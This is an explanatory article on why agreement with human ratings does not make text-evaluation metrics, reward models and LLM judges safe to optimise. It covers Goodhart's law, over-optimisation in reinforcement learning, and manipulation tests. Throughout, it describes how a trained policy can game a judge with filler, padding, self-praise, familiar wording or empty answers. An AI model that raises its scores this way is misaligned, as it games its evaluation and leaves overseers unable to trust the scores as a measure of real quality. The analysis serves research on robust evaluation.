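# Gaming Evaluation Metrics: Why Agreement with Human Ratings Does Not Make a Score Safe to Optimise

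## What evaluation metrics measure and how they become targets

An evaluation metric gives an output a numerical score meant to represent its quality. In research on language models, the output is usually a text, such as a translation, a summary, an answer or a review of a scientific paper, and the metric is a program used in place of a human reader. Developers use metrics to compare systems and to check whether a new version is better than the last. Increasingly, they also use metrics as objectives, selecting texts, training models and rewriting instructions to raise the score. Gaming a metric means raising the score without improving the quality it represents, whether intentionally or not.

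Researchers usually check a metric by collecting human ratings for a set of texts, running the metric on the same texts and measuring how closely the two sets of scores agree. Normally nobody wrote those texts to score well on the metric, and the agreement may not hold once people start writing to raise their scores.

Metrics exist because human readers are slow and expensive. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, call human judgement the gold standard for text quality but too slow and costly at large scale. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, wrote that a human evaluation could take months and that the labour could not be reused. A changed system produces new translations, which need new ratings. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, pointed out that developers need to evaluate constantly.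 If a rater needs two minutes per answer, scoring a million answers for a training run would take more than 33,000 hours, or nearly seventeen years of full-time work for one person.

### Substitutes for human raters

The oldest substitutes for human ratings still in wide use count shared words. BLEU counts how many short word sequences in a machine translation also occur in one or more human translations of the same passage, and it penalises candidates that are too short. ROUGE, which dates from 2004 and is used mostly for summaries, counts how much of the human text's wording appears in the candidate. Both compare the candidate with a reference, which is another text for the same task. A reference need not be a perfect answer, and Papineni acknowledged that no single gold standard exists, since many correct translations differ in word choice and order. His group offered BLEU as an "automated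 understudy" to skilled human judges for when developers need quick or frequent evaluation.

A metric that counts shared words can score a false sentence above a correct one. If the reference is "The minister resigned on Tuesday", the correct candidate "The minister stepped down on Tuesday" shares four of its six words with it. The false candidate "The minister resigned on Monday" shares four of its five, so it scores higher.

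Embedding metrics reduce the problem. BERTScore, from 2019, uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other. This places "stepped down" close to "resigned", but it also places "Monday" close to "Tuesday", so getting the day wrong may barely lower the score.

A reward model learns from raters who see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training adjusts the model until the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones. Commonly, the first answer's score minus the second's determines the predicted probability that a rater would choose the first. A difference of zero gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a difference of two gives about 88 per cent. The model is called a reward model because its score serves as the reward when developers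 train another model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) observed that researchers had often seen performance suffer from too much optimisation against a reward model, but had not measured the effect carefully because human preference data was so expensive to collect. They replaced the human raters with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model, which makes large experiments affordable. However, the "true quality" in such experiments is itself the output of a model, which can be wrong.

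The most flexible substitute is a judge, a language model that a developer prompts or fine-tunes to score outputs or to pick the better of two. The developer writes down what to look for, such as accuracy, coverage or tone, and the judge returns a verdict, often with reasons. Judges come in several arrangements:

- A judge that scores one output at a time gives a number on a scale, say from 1 to 10. Such scores are easy to average and easy to use as a reward, but the judge has to apply the scale evenly across thousands of separate readings.
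- A judge that compares two outputs only has to name the better one. Developers then report a win rate, which depends on the opponent as well as on the system under test.
- Either kind can work with a reference or without. A reference gives the judge something on the same task to compare the answer with. Without one, the judge has only the task, the answer and whatever it learned in training, which is convenient for open-ended work where nobody has written a reference.

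Xu and colleagues study evaluation with a reference, and one of the fields they cover is peer review. A paper has no single correct review, so it makes sense to treat the reference here as another informed account of the same paper.

### How a score becomes a target

The simplest way to turn a score into a target is best-of-n sampling. A model writes n answers to the same prompt, the metric scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. This often works well. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an OpenAI post from April 2022, reported that even choosing the best of four answers brought a significant gain in human preference. But the metric is now used to choose which answers people see as well as to measure them, so if it overrates some feature, answers with that feature will be chosen more often than they deserve.

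Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model. The model in training, called the policy, writes an answer, the metric scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less so. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. Reinforcement learning can make a behaviour common even if the original model would have shown it once in a million answers, whereas best-of-n can only choose among answers the model already writes with some frequency. The RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a lecture on reinforcement learning from human feedback (training of this kind with a reward model as the metric), describes the method as a very strong optimiser that extracts all the available reward from its environment. It also describes the reward as a learned model that is "at best correlated" with the quality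 developers care about.

To compare the two methods, researchers need a common measure of optimisation. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a trained model has moved from its starting point. To calculate it, they sample answers from the trained model, divide each answer's probability under that model by its probability under the original, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the model hasn't changed. OpenAI gives the example of sampling from a model repeatedly and keeping the first answer that falls in a chosen set. The divergence is then the negative logarithm of the set's original probability, which is about 4.6 in natural logarithms if one answer in a hundred qualifies.

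Best-of-n has a neat formula too. Suppose ties are rare, and consider an answer whose score beats a fraction *u* of everything the model writes. Selection makes that answer *n* · *u*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm over the selected answers gives

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The distance is about 0.64 for the best of 4, about 1.8 for the best of 16, and about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The computation needed grows in proportion to *n*, while the distance grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so developers who want to move a model far generally train it instead.

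The divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the starting model, but not in which direction. Two policies can be equally far from the same model when one is much improved and the other is full of padding. What a given distance means also depends on the optimisation method. Gao and his colleagues found that the relation between optimisation and the gold score takes a different mathematical form for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning.

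Developers can also search over a model's instructions without changing the model. In automatic prompt search, a program proposes new wordings of the prompt, runs the model with each on a set of practice tasks, averages the scores, then keeps the best wordings and varies them again. The same loop works on agent designs, which are the arrangements of prompts, tools and steps a model uses to work through a long task. The search resembles best-of-n, but it selects a method for producing outputs rather than a single output. This difference matters if the metric has a flaw. Suppose a judge gives higher marks to answers that begin by listing their own merits. Best-of-n will pick such an answer if one is among the samples, but a prompt search that finds the instruction "begin by listing the merits of your answer" raises the score on every task.

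Leaderboards, public tables that rank systems by score, give developers a reason to optimise the metric, because a high place brings attention and customers. Developers try variants in private, keep the features that scored well and copy what worked for their rivals. Even if they all act in good faith, the systems at the top will tend to be there partly because they are better and partly because they suit the metric. Hardly anyone outside a company can tell how many variants it tried before submitting one, whereas the *n* in best-of-n is known exactly.

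### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

The worry that a measure loses its value when people use it as a target is older than any of these systems. It arose in two fields at about the same time.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, wrote in 1976 that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to distort the processes it was meant to monitor. Versions of the idea go back to 1969. One of his examples was school achievement tests, which he thought might well be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence. When the scores become the goal of the teaching, he argued, they lose that value and distort the education as well. He described an experiment in Texarkana in which outside contractors were to be paid according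 to their pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. They defended this by pointing out, correctly, that the agreed goal was to improve scores on that one test. A reinforcement learning algorithm is likewise given the goal of raising a particular score.

Campbell also drew on studies of Soviet industry, where several indices had been useful summaries of factory output until planners made them official goals. A nail factory would make the largest nails if its target was total weight and the smallest if its target was the number of nails, so replacing one measure with the other changed the distortion without removing it.

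The British economist Charles Goodhart, later Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, reached a similar idea through monetary statistics. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the first reference to what became "Goodhart's Law" is in a paper he gave at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, published the following year. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The regularity he had in mind linked the amount of money in an economy to incomes, and so to inflation. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that reads as Goodhart's own recollection, explains that central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation and looked for something they could manage more directly. Each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had so far shown the steadiest relation to national income.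 By 1975 many of those relations had broken down.

As the post acknowledges, that alone would prove little, because the oil shock and a property boom and bust had upset economies everywhere. The more striking observation in the post is that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. McIntyre (2000) cites a plausible explanation from a reference book, *Pears Cyclopaedia*, that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets. A bank under a limit on one kind of money can do its business in another. Still, the evidence was thin for a law. The post describes the remark as a humorous "throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

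Others later wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law. Hoskin (1996) wrote in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took up the idea in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities. The entry *Goodhart’s Law* in FORRT's glossary of open scholarship credits her with the familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and notes that she was writing about examination performance.

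Each restatement widened the claim. Goodhart wrote that a statistical relation tends to collapse, Campbell described growing pressure, and the later, popular version allows no exceptions. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, remark that people have stretched the term, perhaps to the point of ambiguity, and they separate several ways in which optimising a metric can fail. Taken literally, the popular version is too strong for language models. OpenAI's best of four optimised a proxy, and people liked the results better. According to the RLHF Book, optimising the proxy during training typically improves the true objective at first and harms it later.

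So a metric can serve as a target for a while, and some metrics may serve for longer than others. People customarily trust a higher score to mean better work if the metric agrees with human ratings. Xu and colleagues hold that this agreement is insufficient once people optimise for the score. They also require that the score not rise when someone alters a text without adding anything relevant to the task.

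## Correlation with human ratings and what it establishes

A metric has statistical alignment if its scores correlate with human ratings on ordinary outputs, meaning outputs that nobody has altered to raise the score. The term comes from Xu and colleagues, but the requirement is much older. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes alignment with human judgements as the typical test of whether an LLM judge is valid. Researchers report alignment in several ways, including correlations with quality ratings, correlations between rankings of systems, and rates of agreement with human preferences. A judge can do well on one measure and badly on another.

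### Spearman's rank correlation

Xu and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. They rank a set of outputs by human rating, rank the same outputs by the metric's score, and measure how closely the two rankings match. If several people rated an output, they average those ratings first. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of outputs and *d* is the difference between an output's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Only the order matters. A judge that gives nothing but sevens, eights and nines can still correlate well with people who use the whole scale.

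Suppose people rank six answers from 1 (best) to 6, and a judge gives the same ranking but swaps the third and fourth. Two answers are then out of place by one rank each, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94. That would be an excellent result. The judges Xu and colleagues tested reached between 0.21 and 0.63.

Suppose we now add the same filler to all six answers, such as a closing paragraph about how thorough the answer is, and every score rises by one point. The average score goes from 5.5 to 6.5, although no answer has improved. The ranks haven't changed, so ρ is still 0.94, which means that correlation cannot detect inflation that affects every output equally.

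Suppose instead that only the worst answer uses the filler, which moves it from last place to first and the other five down one place each. Σd² is now 32, and ρ falls to 1 − 192/210, or about 0.09.

| Answer | Human rank | Judge's score | Judge's rank | Score, filler on all | Rank | Score, filler on F only | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
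| C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| F | 6 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| ρ | | | 0.94 | | 0.94 | | 0.09 |

So correlation can reveal selective inflation, but only if the sample includes an inflated answer and a person has rated it. Ordinary validation samples contain few such answers or none. Checking the judge again after training may not help, because the policy may have learned to put the filler in every answer. The new sample would then resemble the case in which all six answers have it, and the correlation may be as high as before. To detect the inflation, a researcher would have to mix answers from before and after training and have people rate them together.

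### Answers, systems and scores

Item-level correlation compares the human and automatic scores of single answers. System-level correlation averages each system's scores over many answers, then compares the human and automatic rankings of systems. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, so a judge that is unreliable on single answers can still rank systems well.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured agreement on both single comparisons and system rankings, using the same data. Five judges re-judged 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous answers. On single comparisons, the judges' median agreement with the voter was only 0.22 in Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the rankings of the nine systems, Han and Kim used Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs that two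 rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Two judges reached 0.89, reversing only two of the 36 pairs, while the worst reached 0.17, reversing 15. Weak agreement on single comparisons can therefore occur alongside a good ranking, but it doesn't guarantee one.

System-level correlation also depends on which systems are compared. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on evaluating search systems, points out that a high correlation is easier to reach with a larger and more varied set, even if the judge struggles to separate the best systems. If a judge orders ten systems correctly except that it reverses the top three, ρ is still 0.95. Developers trying to improve on the best existing system care mostly about those three.

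A high correlation also does not mean that the scores themselves are right. *FindLink* (2026), a paper on assessing scientific connections, reports a system-level ρ of 0.93 across twelve systems, yet human reviewers gave one of those systems 3.48 out of 5 and the judge gave it 2.25. Of the 54 judges in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 of those also passed a test of whether they agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

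High agreement on individual verdicts does not guarantee accurate overall scores. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had thirteen judge models mark the answers that nine other models gave to 400 trivia questions. Each question came with reference answers, and human markers agreed with one another almost perfectly, so there was little room for differences of taste. Even so, judges that agreed with people on a high percentage of answers sometimes gave a system a score 10 to 20 points away from the human one.

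Suppose people accept 60 of 100 answers and the judge disagrees with them on ten. If it wrongly accepts five and wrongly rejects five, it also accepts 60 in total. If all ten errors are wrong acceptances, it accepts 70, though agreement is 90 per cent in both cases. Thakur and colleagues estimated that most of their judges leaned towards "correct" when they were not applying the criteria properly.

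Chance also inflates raw agreement. When people accept 90 of 100 answers, a program that accepts every answer agrees with them 90 per cent of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is zero. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons with expert human verdicts, and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. Chance may not explain the whole gap, since their raw figure leaves out the comparisons that people called ties. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, but the judges near that level of agreement had a kappa of about 0.5.

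### Where correlation is the right test

Correlation with human ratings is the right thing to check when comparing systems that nobody has tuned to the judge. The uniform inflation that ρ misses does no harm here, because adding a point to every system's score doesn't change their order. Thakur and colleagues compare such a judge to a very strict teacher who marks everyone too low but may rank the class just as anyone else would. In their tests, Mistral 7B, a small model that marked single answers rather poorly, ranked the nine systems almost exactly as people did, with a ρ of 0.98.

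A judge can also predict general opinion better than one more human rater would. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) compared each of 36 people's coherence ratings with the average of everyone else's, and a GPT-5 judge tracked the group average better than 29 of the 36. The judge was about as informative as two randomly chosen raters. Han and Kim found something similar on 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference. Each of their two best-aligned judges needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce that preference reliably on 22 pairs, while it took 50 or more human votes to do so on eight of them.

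More verdicts help only if the judge's errors are random. Han and Kim's worst-aligned judge failed to settle on the human preference for 16 of the 23 pairs at any sample size they tried. Without human ratings, a developer could not have told this judge from the good ones.

The strongest argument for correlating metrics with human ratings is that resistance to manipulation cannot show that a metric measures anything people value. A metric that gives every text a score of 5 is impossible to game, since no filler can raise the score, but it is useless. Some comparison with human judgement is needed to show that a metric is measuring something of value, and correlation is the usual one.

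### From agreement to a target

Developers go further when they use the judge's score as something to maximise. Their reasoning, which they seldom write out, needs three premises:

1. The judge agrees with people on a sample of outputs.
2. The outputs produced under optimisation resemble that sample.
3. Human ratings track quality on those outputs too.

If all three hold, a higher score is good evidence of better work. Validation studies normally test only the agreement on the sample.

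The degree to which LLM judges agree with human raters has to be measured for each task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that correlated judges' scores with experts' scores, and the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94. Even a high correlation doesn't show why the judge agrees with the experts. The judge may be applying the criteria in its instructions or responding to something that merely tends to accompany good work.

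One candidate is familiarity. A text's perplexity measures how surprising it is to a language model, and is low when the model would have thought each next word likely. *Evaluating the Evaluator*, by Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, compared perplexity with three ways of prompting a judge: asking only for a quality score, naming the criterion, and giving a full rubric that explained when to award each mark. The comparison covered 34 criteria from eight datasets with human ratings. For criteria concerned with the text itself, such as fluency, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, against 0.44 for prompted judges, even though it is calculated without any instructions.

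Across all the criteria, more detailed rubrics raised the correlation by at most 4 per cent. For GPT-4 Turbo it was 0.468 with only the name of the criterion and 0.469 with the full rubric. A strong model may already be able to judge "coherence" without a definition, or it may mostly give higher scores to text that resembles its training data, regardless of the rubric. These figures are consistent with both explanations, but familiarity clearly doesn't account for all of the agreement with human ratings. On a set of step-by-step reasoning problems, perplexity reached a correlation of only 0.16, while judges with a full rubric reached 0.39.

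*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) gives more direct evidence. GPT-4 and human experts rated summaries of news articles for coherence. Summaries that GPT-4 scored 5 had an average perplexity of 5.3, and those it scored 2 averaged 8.2. For the experts, the corresponding averages were 6.4 and 6.8, so their scores were much less related to how predictable the text was. In another test, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated summaries without seeing the articles, and its average correlation with the experts fell only from 0.29 to 0.21. About two thirds of the correlation remained even for factual consistency with the article, which nobody can check without the article.

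Both studies used models that are now old, and current judges may rely less on such cues. The cues are useful in ordinary text, because clumsy summaries tend to be worse in other ways too. Optimisation causes problems because a policy can make its text more predictable without making it more accurate. For example, a sentence repeated fifty times has very low perplexity. If a judge agrees with people partly because it favours familiar text, that part of the agreement may disappear once a policy is rewarded for familiarity.

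Much therefore depends on whether optimised outputs resemble the sample. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes this condition in its definition of a proxy, the reward that a designer optimises in place of the true one. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that a particular base policy produces. The two rewards may differ by any amount in situations and actions that the base policy rarely or never produces.

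In one example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. The true aim is to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy is average speed, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. They also simulated pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and trained a language model from human feedback. In all four settings, the proxy and true rewards correlated under the base policy. When reinforcement learning optimised the proxy alone, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below the base policy's. They also prove that a stronger correlation lets a designer put a weaker constraint on how far the new policy moves from the base policy. Correlation is therefore useful even when the proxy is optimised, as long as the policy stays close to the behaviour on which the correlation was measured.

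How far the outputs move from those in the validation sample depends on the optimisation method. If we choose the highest-scoring of four outputs, a very rare trick will still be very rare, so the sample still represents the outputs fairly well. Reinforcement learning, however, can lead the model to use the trick in most of its answers.

Thakur and colleagues gave their judges two sets of crude answers that no validation sample would include. Every reply was "Yes" in one set and "Sure" in the other, and all were wrong. Llama-2 70B, which agreed with people fairly well on real answers, accepted a significant number of them. The researchers suspect that a judge given a wholly irrelevant answer may grade the reference answer instead, but they did not establish the cause.

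An even simpler marker in the same study accepted any answer that contained the reference answer. Its ranking of the nine systems correlated at 0.99 with the human ranking, about as well as GPT-4 Turbo's did. But a system could game this marker by answering every question about English history with a list of all the English monarchs. Nobody had trained the nine systems to score well on this marker, so nothing had pushed them to answer this way.

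Even if a judge matched human ratings perfectly, including on optimised outputs, its score would be only as good as those ratings. Han and Kim note that a judge closer to Arena voters has preferences more like theirs, but its verdicts are not necessarily more correct. In comparisons where three of their judges each picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8 per cent of the time. If their disagreements were independent, the figure would have been 3.5 per cent. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have chosen the worse answer, and a single vote is not enough to tell which.

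Averaging over several raters removes individual errors but not mistakes that most of them make, and the way an answer is written can sway raters. If a policy learns to write answers that mislead people and the judge in the same way, the correlation between their scores will stay high on the optimised outputs even though the answers have not improved.

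## The difference between gaming a metric and improving

A correlation with human ratings shows how a metric scores unaltered texts. To learn what happens when somebody changes a text to raise its score, a researcher has to make such changes and score the text again. Xu and colleagues test metrics with two kinds of change. A degradation removes or corrupts information relevant to the task, and the score should fall. A manipulation aims for a higher score without adding any such information, and the score should not rise. They say that a metric has strategic alignment if it passes both kinds of test.

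They use six degradations:

- Random replacement swaps the text for one about a different task of the same kind, such as a review of another paper.
- Sentence deletion removes every other sentence but keeps the headings and layout.
- Deletion and completion removes the same sentences, then has a language model fill the gaps using only what remains.
- A surface report replaces the text with one written from thin material, such as the abstract of the paper under review.
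- Ultra-concise compression shortens the text drastically, for example to a tenth of its length.
- An opinion flip reverses the verdict, for example from accept to reject, but keeps the structure and vocabulary.

The six manipulations are:

- Rephrasing has a language model rewrite the text in a particular style with the same meaning.
- Meaningless elongation adds the same empty sentences to every text.
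- A positive opinion shift makes the text more favourable.
- A negative opinion shift makes it less favourable.
- A neutral opinion shift hedges every claim, so that "the method is effective" becomes "the method may have some merit".
- An extreme opinion shift inflates every claim, so that "a reasonable approach" becomes "a groundbreaking contribution".

An opinion flip counts as a degradation because it reverses the reviewer's verdict and so misinforms readers about what the reviewer concluded. The score should therefore fall. A negative shift, which makes the tone harsher, counts as a manipulation. It may leave most of the content intact, so the score need not fall, but there is no reason for it to rise.

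For each change, Xu and colleagues compare the scores before and after with a paired t-test. The metric passes a degradation test if the average score falls by a statistically significant amount, and a manipulation test if it does not rise by a significant amount. They also report the size of the change as a standardised mean difference,

d = (M₂ − M₁) / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2),

where M₁ and M₂ are the average scores before and after, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. If the average goes from 6.0 to 6.5 and both standard deviations are 1, *d* is 0.5. Dividing by the spread lets them compare metrics that use different scales.

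A metric can pass a manipulation test because the experiment was too small or noisy to detect a real rise in scores. Suppose filler adds 0.2 points on average, and the change varies between texts with a standard deviation of 1. With 25 texts, the t statistic is 0.2/(1/√25) = 1.0, which isn't significant, so the metric passes. With 200 texts it is 2.8, and the same metric fails. A pass therefore means more if the sample is large and the average change, *d*, is close to zero.

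### Why a metric has to pass both tests

A metric that gives every text a 5 passes every manipulation test but fails every degradation test, because half a review still gets a 5 and so does a review of the wrong paper. A word count correctly falls when someone deletes every other sentence, but it also rises with every line of filler.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) make a similar point about people in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, which studies how students, job applicants and businesses divide their effort when someone scores them. They note that a rule that nobody's behaviour can affect removes the risk of gaming, but also the chance to encourage behaviour that the evaluator values.

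With human workers, it can still be best to ignore a measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing if the builder neglects those entirely. In their model, any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to focus only on finishing on time, so the best contract is a fixed wage. They saw the same problem in the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, where critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test instead of encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

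This result assumes that people enjoy work up to a point and will do some without a bonus, so paying everyone the same can be sensible. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent, so a constant metric cannot train a model. If every answer earns the same reward, the scores give the training procedure no basis for making one answer more probable than another.

### Error, bias, gaming and improvement

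A score can also be wrong when nobody is gaming it. For example, if the judge tends to add a point to reviews of more than 500 words, a review of that length that deserves a 6 out of 10 will probably get a 7.

| Case | What happens | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | The judge reads the same short review twice | 6 | 5, then 7 |
| Standing bias | The reviewer happened to write 520 words | 6 | 7 |
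| Gaming | The reviewer pads 300 words to 520 | 6, still 6 | 6, then 7 |
| Improvement | The reviewer finds a mistake in the paper's proof and explains it | 6, then 7 | 6, then 7 |

Averaging several readings removes most of the random error but not the bias. The bias does little harm if all the reviews are about the same length, but it can be gamed when a reviewer, or a training procedure, starts changing texts in the direction it rewards. Random error can be gamed too, since a reviewer could resubmit the same review until it happened to get a 7. In the table, gaming and improvement change the scores in exactly the same way, so a developer who sees only the scores cannot tell which has occurred.

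*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines the difference in terms of cause and effect. Gaming changes the predicted quality but not the true quality, while improvement changes both. In the paper's example, a software company screens job applicants with a program that considers their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants realise this and contribute more. If contributing teaches people to program, the applicants improve. If skilled programmers merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions raise applicants' scores without making them more skilled.

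Contributions and skill are correlated in both cases, so we cannot tell from the correlation which case is true. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is, in general, as hard as discovering which features cause which others.

A metric can encourage improvement even if what it measures has no effect on quality. Suppose applicants' code contributions reflect their skill but don't increase it. If the easiest way to contribute more is to learn to program better, applicants will learn, and their skill will rise. Whether a metric encourages gaming therefore depends partly on how much effort each way of raising the score takes.

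### How effort moves from content to style

Suppose the quality of a text is its content, *c*, and a metric gives it a score of *c* + 2*s*, where *s* is its style. Each writer has 2*a* units of effort to divide between content and style, and *a* is higher for more able writers. At first nobody is trying to raise the score, and each writer splits the effort evenly, so *c* = *s* = *a*. Quality is then *a* and the score is 3*a*, so the two correlate perfectly.

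Then the writers start to earn money for their scores. Each unit of effort on content adds one point and each unit on style adds two, so they put all their effort into style. Now *c* = 0, *s* = 2*a*, and the score is 4*a*.

| Writer | *a* | Quality before | Score before | Quality after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 12 |

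Every score has risen by a third, the writers are still ranked in the same order, and the texts have no content left. The new scores would still correlate perfectly with the old human ratings. Accurate ratings of the new texts would all be zero, so their correlation with the scores would be undefined.

Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that assessment can identify the strongest performers and also motivate people to do better. Here the metric still identifies the strongest writers perfectly, so an employer who only wants to find the most able one could keep using it. It would not help a reader who wants something worth reading.

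Cutting content from any of the original texts lowers the metric's score, so the metric also passes a degradation test, and only a manipulation test reveals the problem.

Writers work on style because it raises the score with less effort than content does. If a unit of style took three units of effort, each unit of effort would add two thirds of a point through style and one point through content, so the same formula would encourage writers to improve their content. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding the measurable task also becomes more attractive when the two tasks are complements, meaning that work on one makes work on the other easier. For example, a writer who tidies up an argument may notice a gap in it.

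A second measure can also help. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, an hour of studying adds 2 points to a student's test score and 2 to the homework score. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test score alone, and an hour of copying homework answers adds 3 to the homework score alone. Cheating therefore earns more than studying if only the test counts. If the grade is the sum of both scores, studying earns 4 points an hour and either form of cheating earns 3, even though studying is not the fastest way to raise either score.

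Their general condition compares an hour of study with the time the student would need to gain the same marks dishonestly. Gaining the same 2 points on each piece of work dishonestly takes 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 hours, which is more than the hour of study it replaces. If it took less than an hour, no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could get the student to spend any time studying.

By this condition, no such use of the score *c* + 2*s* alone can encourage work on content, because half a unit of style adds as much to the score as a whole unit of content. If we add a second measure with weight *w* that responds only to content, such as the number of real mistakes a review finds, a unit of content adds 1 + *w* to the total and a unit of style still adds 2. Effort then returns to content if *w* is greater than 1. This works only if the second measure is hard to game.

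### Hard cases

Rephrasing a muddled review adds no information about the paper, so by Xu and colleagues' definition it should not raise the score. That definition fits what they set out to measure, which is how much useful, truthful and relevant information a text conveys. But the paper's author may find the mistakes faster in a well-organised review, and would probably call it better. If the review is meant to help the author revise the paper, clarity is part of its quality, and a clearer version may deserve a higher score. A developer could check by giving both versions to readers and counting how many of the problems readers understand and fix with each.

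Hedging is harder to classify, because the same words can hide information or convey it honestly. A reviewer who knows that a proof is wrong makes the review less informative by writing that it "may have some weaknesses", but replacing "this proof is wrong" with "this step may be wrong" makes the review more accurate if the reviewer isn't sure. If the truth later comes out, the evaluator can use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to an honest statement of probability. One such rule sets the penalty as the square of the gap between the stated probability that the proof is wrong and the outcome, counted as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a reviewer who thinks the chance is 60 per cent, the average penalty is 0.40 for saying 100 per cent, 0.25 for saying 50 per cent, and 0.24 for saying 60 per cent, which is the lowest possible.

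Listing several possible answers can be a way to game the metric or a proper response. A doctor who cannot yet separate three diagnoses should name all three. A pupil who knows the date of a battle gains nothing by adding two wrong dates, unless the marker accepts any answer that contains the right one, as the simplest marker in the study by Thakur and colleagues did. One remedy is to give 1/*k* of a point for a list of *k* answers that includes the right one. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of one answer then expects 0.9 points for giving it alone and at most 0.33 for a list of three. Someone evenly divided between three answers expects 0.33 either way.

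Practising on old exams teaches pupils both the subject and the habits of the examiners. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation in his book *Measuring Up*. Three are what supporters of testing want from teachers, namely working more effectively, teaching more and working harder. The other four are reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Practising on old exams can involve several of these at once, so it helps to check whether the gains carry over to a different test of the same material. If a class gains 12 points on the usual exam and 5 on an unfamiliar one, about 5 of the 12 points are probably improvement, though the unfamiliar format may also hide some of what the pupils have learned.

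### Whether gaming needs intent

*Strategic Classification* (2015), a paper on people who adapt to automated decisions, defines gaming as the strategic use of methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but give an unintended advantage. The word "strategic" suggests that gaming is deliberate. Miller and colleagues' distinction depends only on what happens to the score and the quality, which makes it easier to apply to training. A policy that learns to pad its answers has raised its score without improving them, whether or not it has anything like an aim. A reviewer whose longest reviews have always had the best ratings may also pad in good faith, believing that longer reviews are better.

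Knowing the scoring rule changes which tricks an optimiser can find. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that earns a judge's top mark. If we select blindly, keeping the highest-scoring of 16 answers without knowing the rule, such an answer will be among them only about once in 600 attempts. A model given the phrase can use it every time. But blind selection can find tricks that nobody could have described beforehand, because it needs only the scores, so keeping the rule secret does little to stop it. Kleinberg and Raghavan do not consider secrecy a robust defence against people either, since anyone who watches the decisions can begin to work out the rule.

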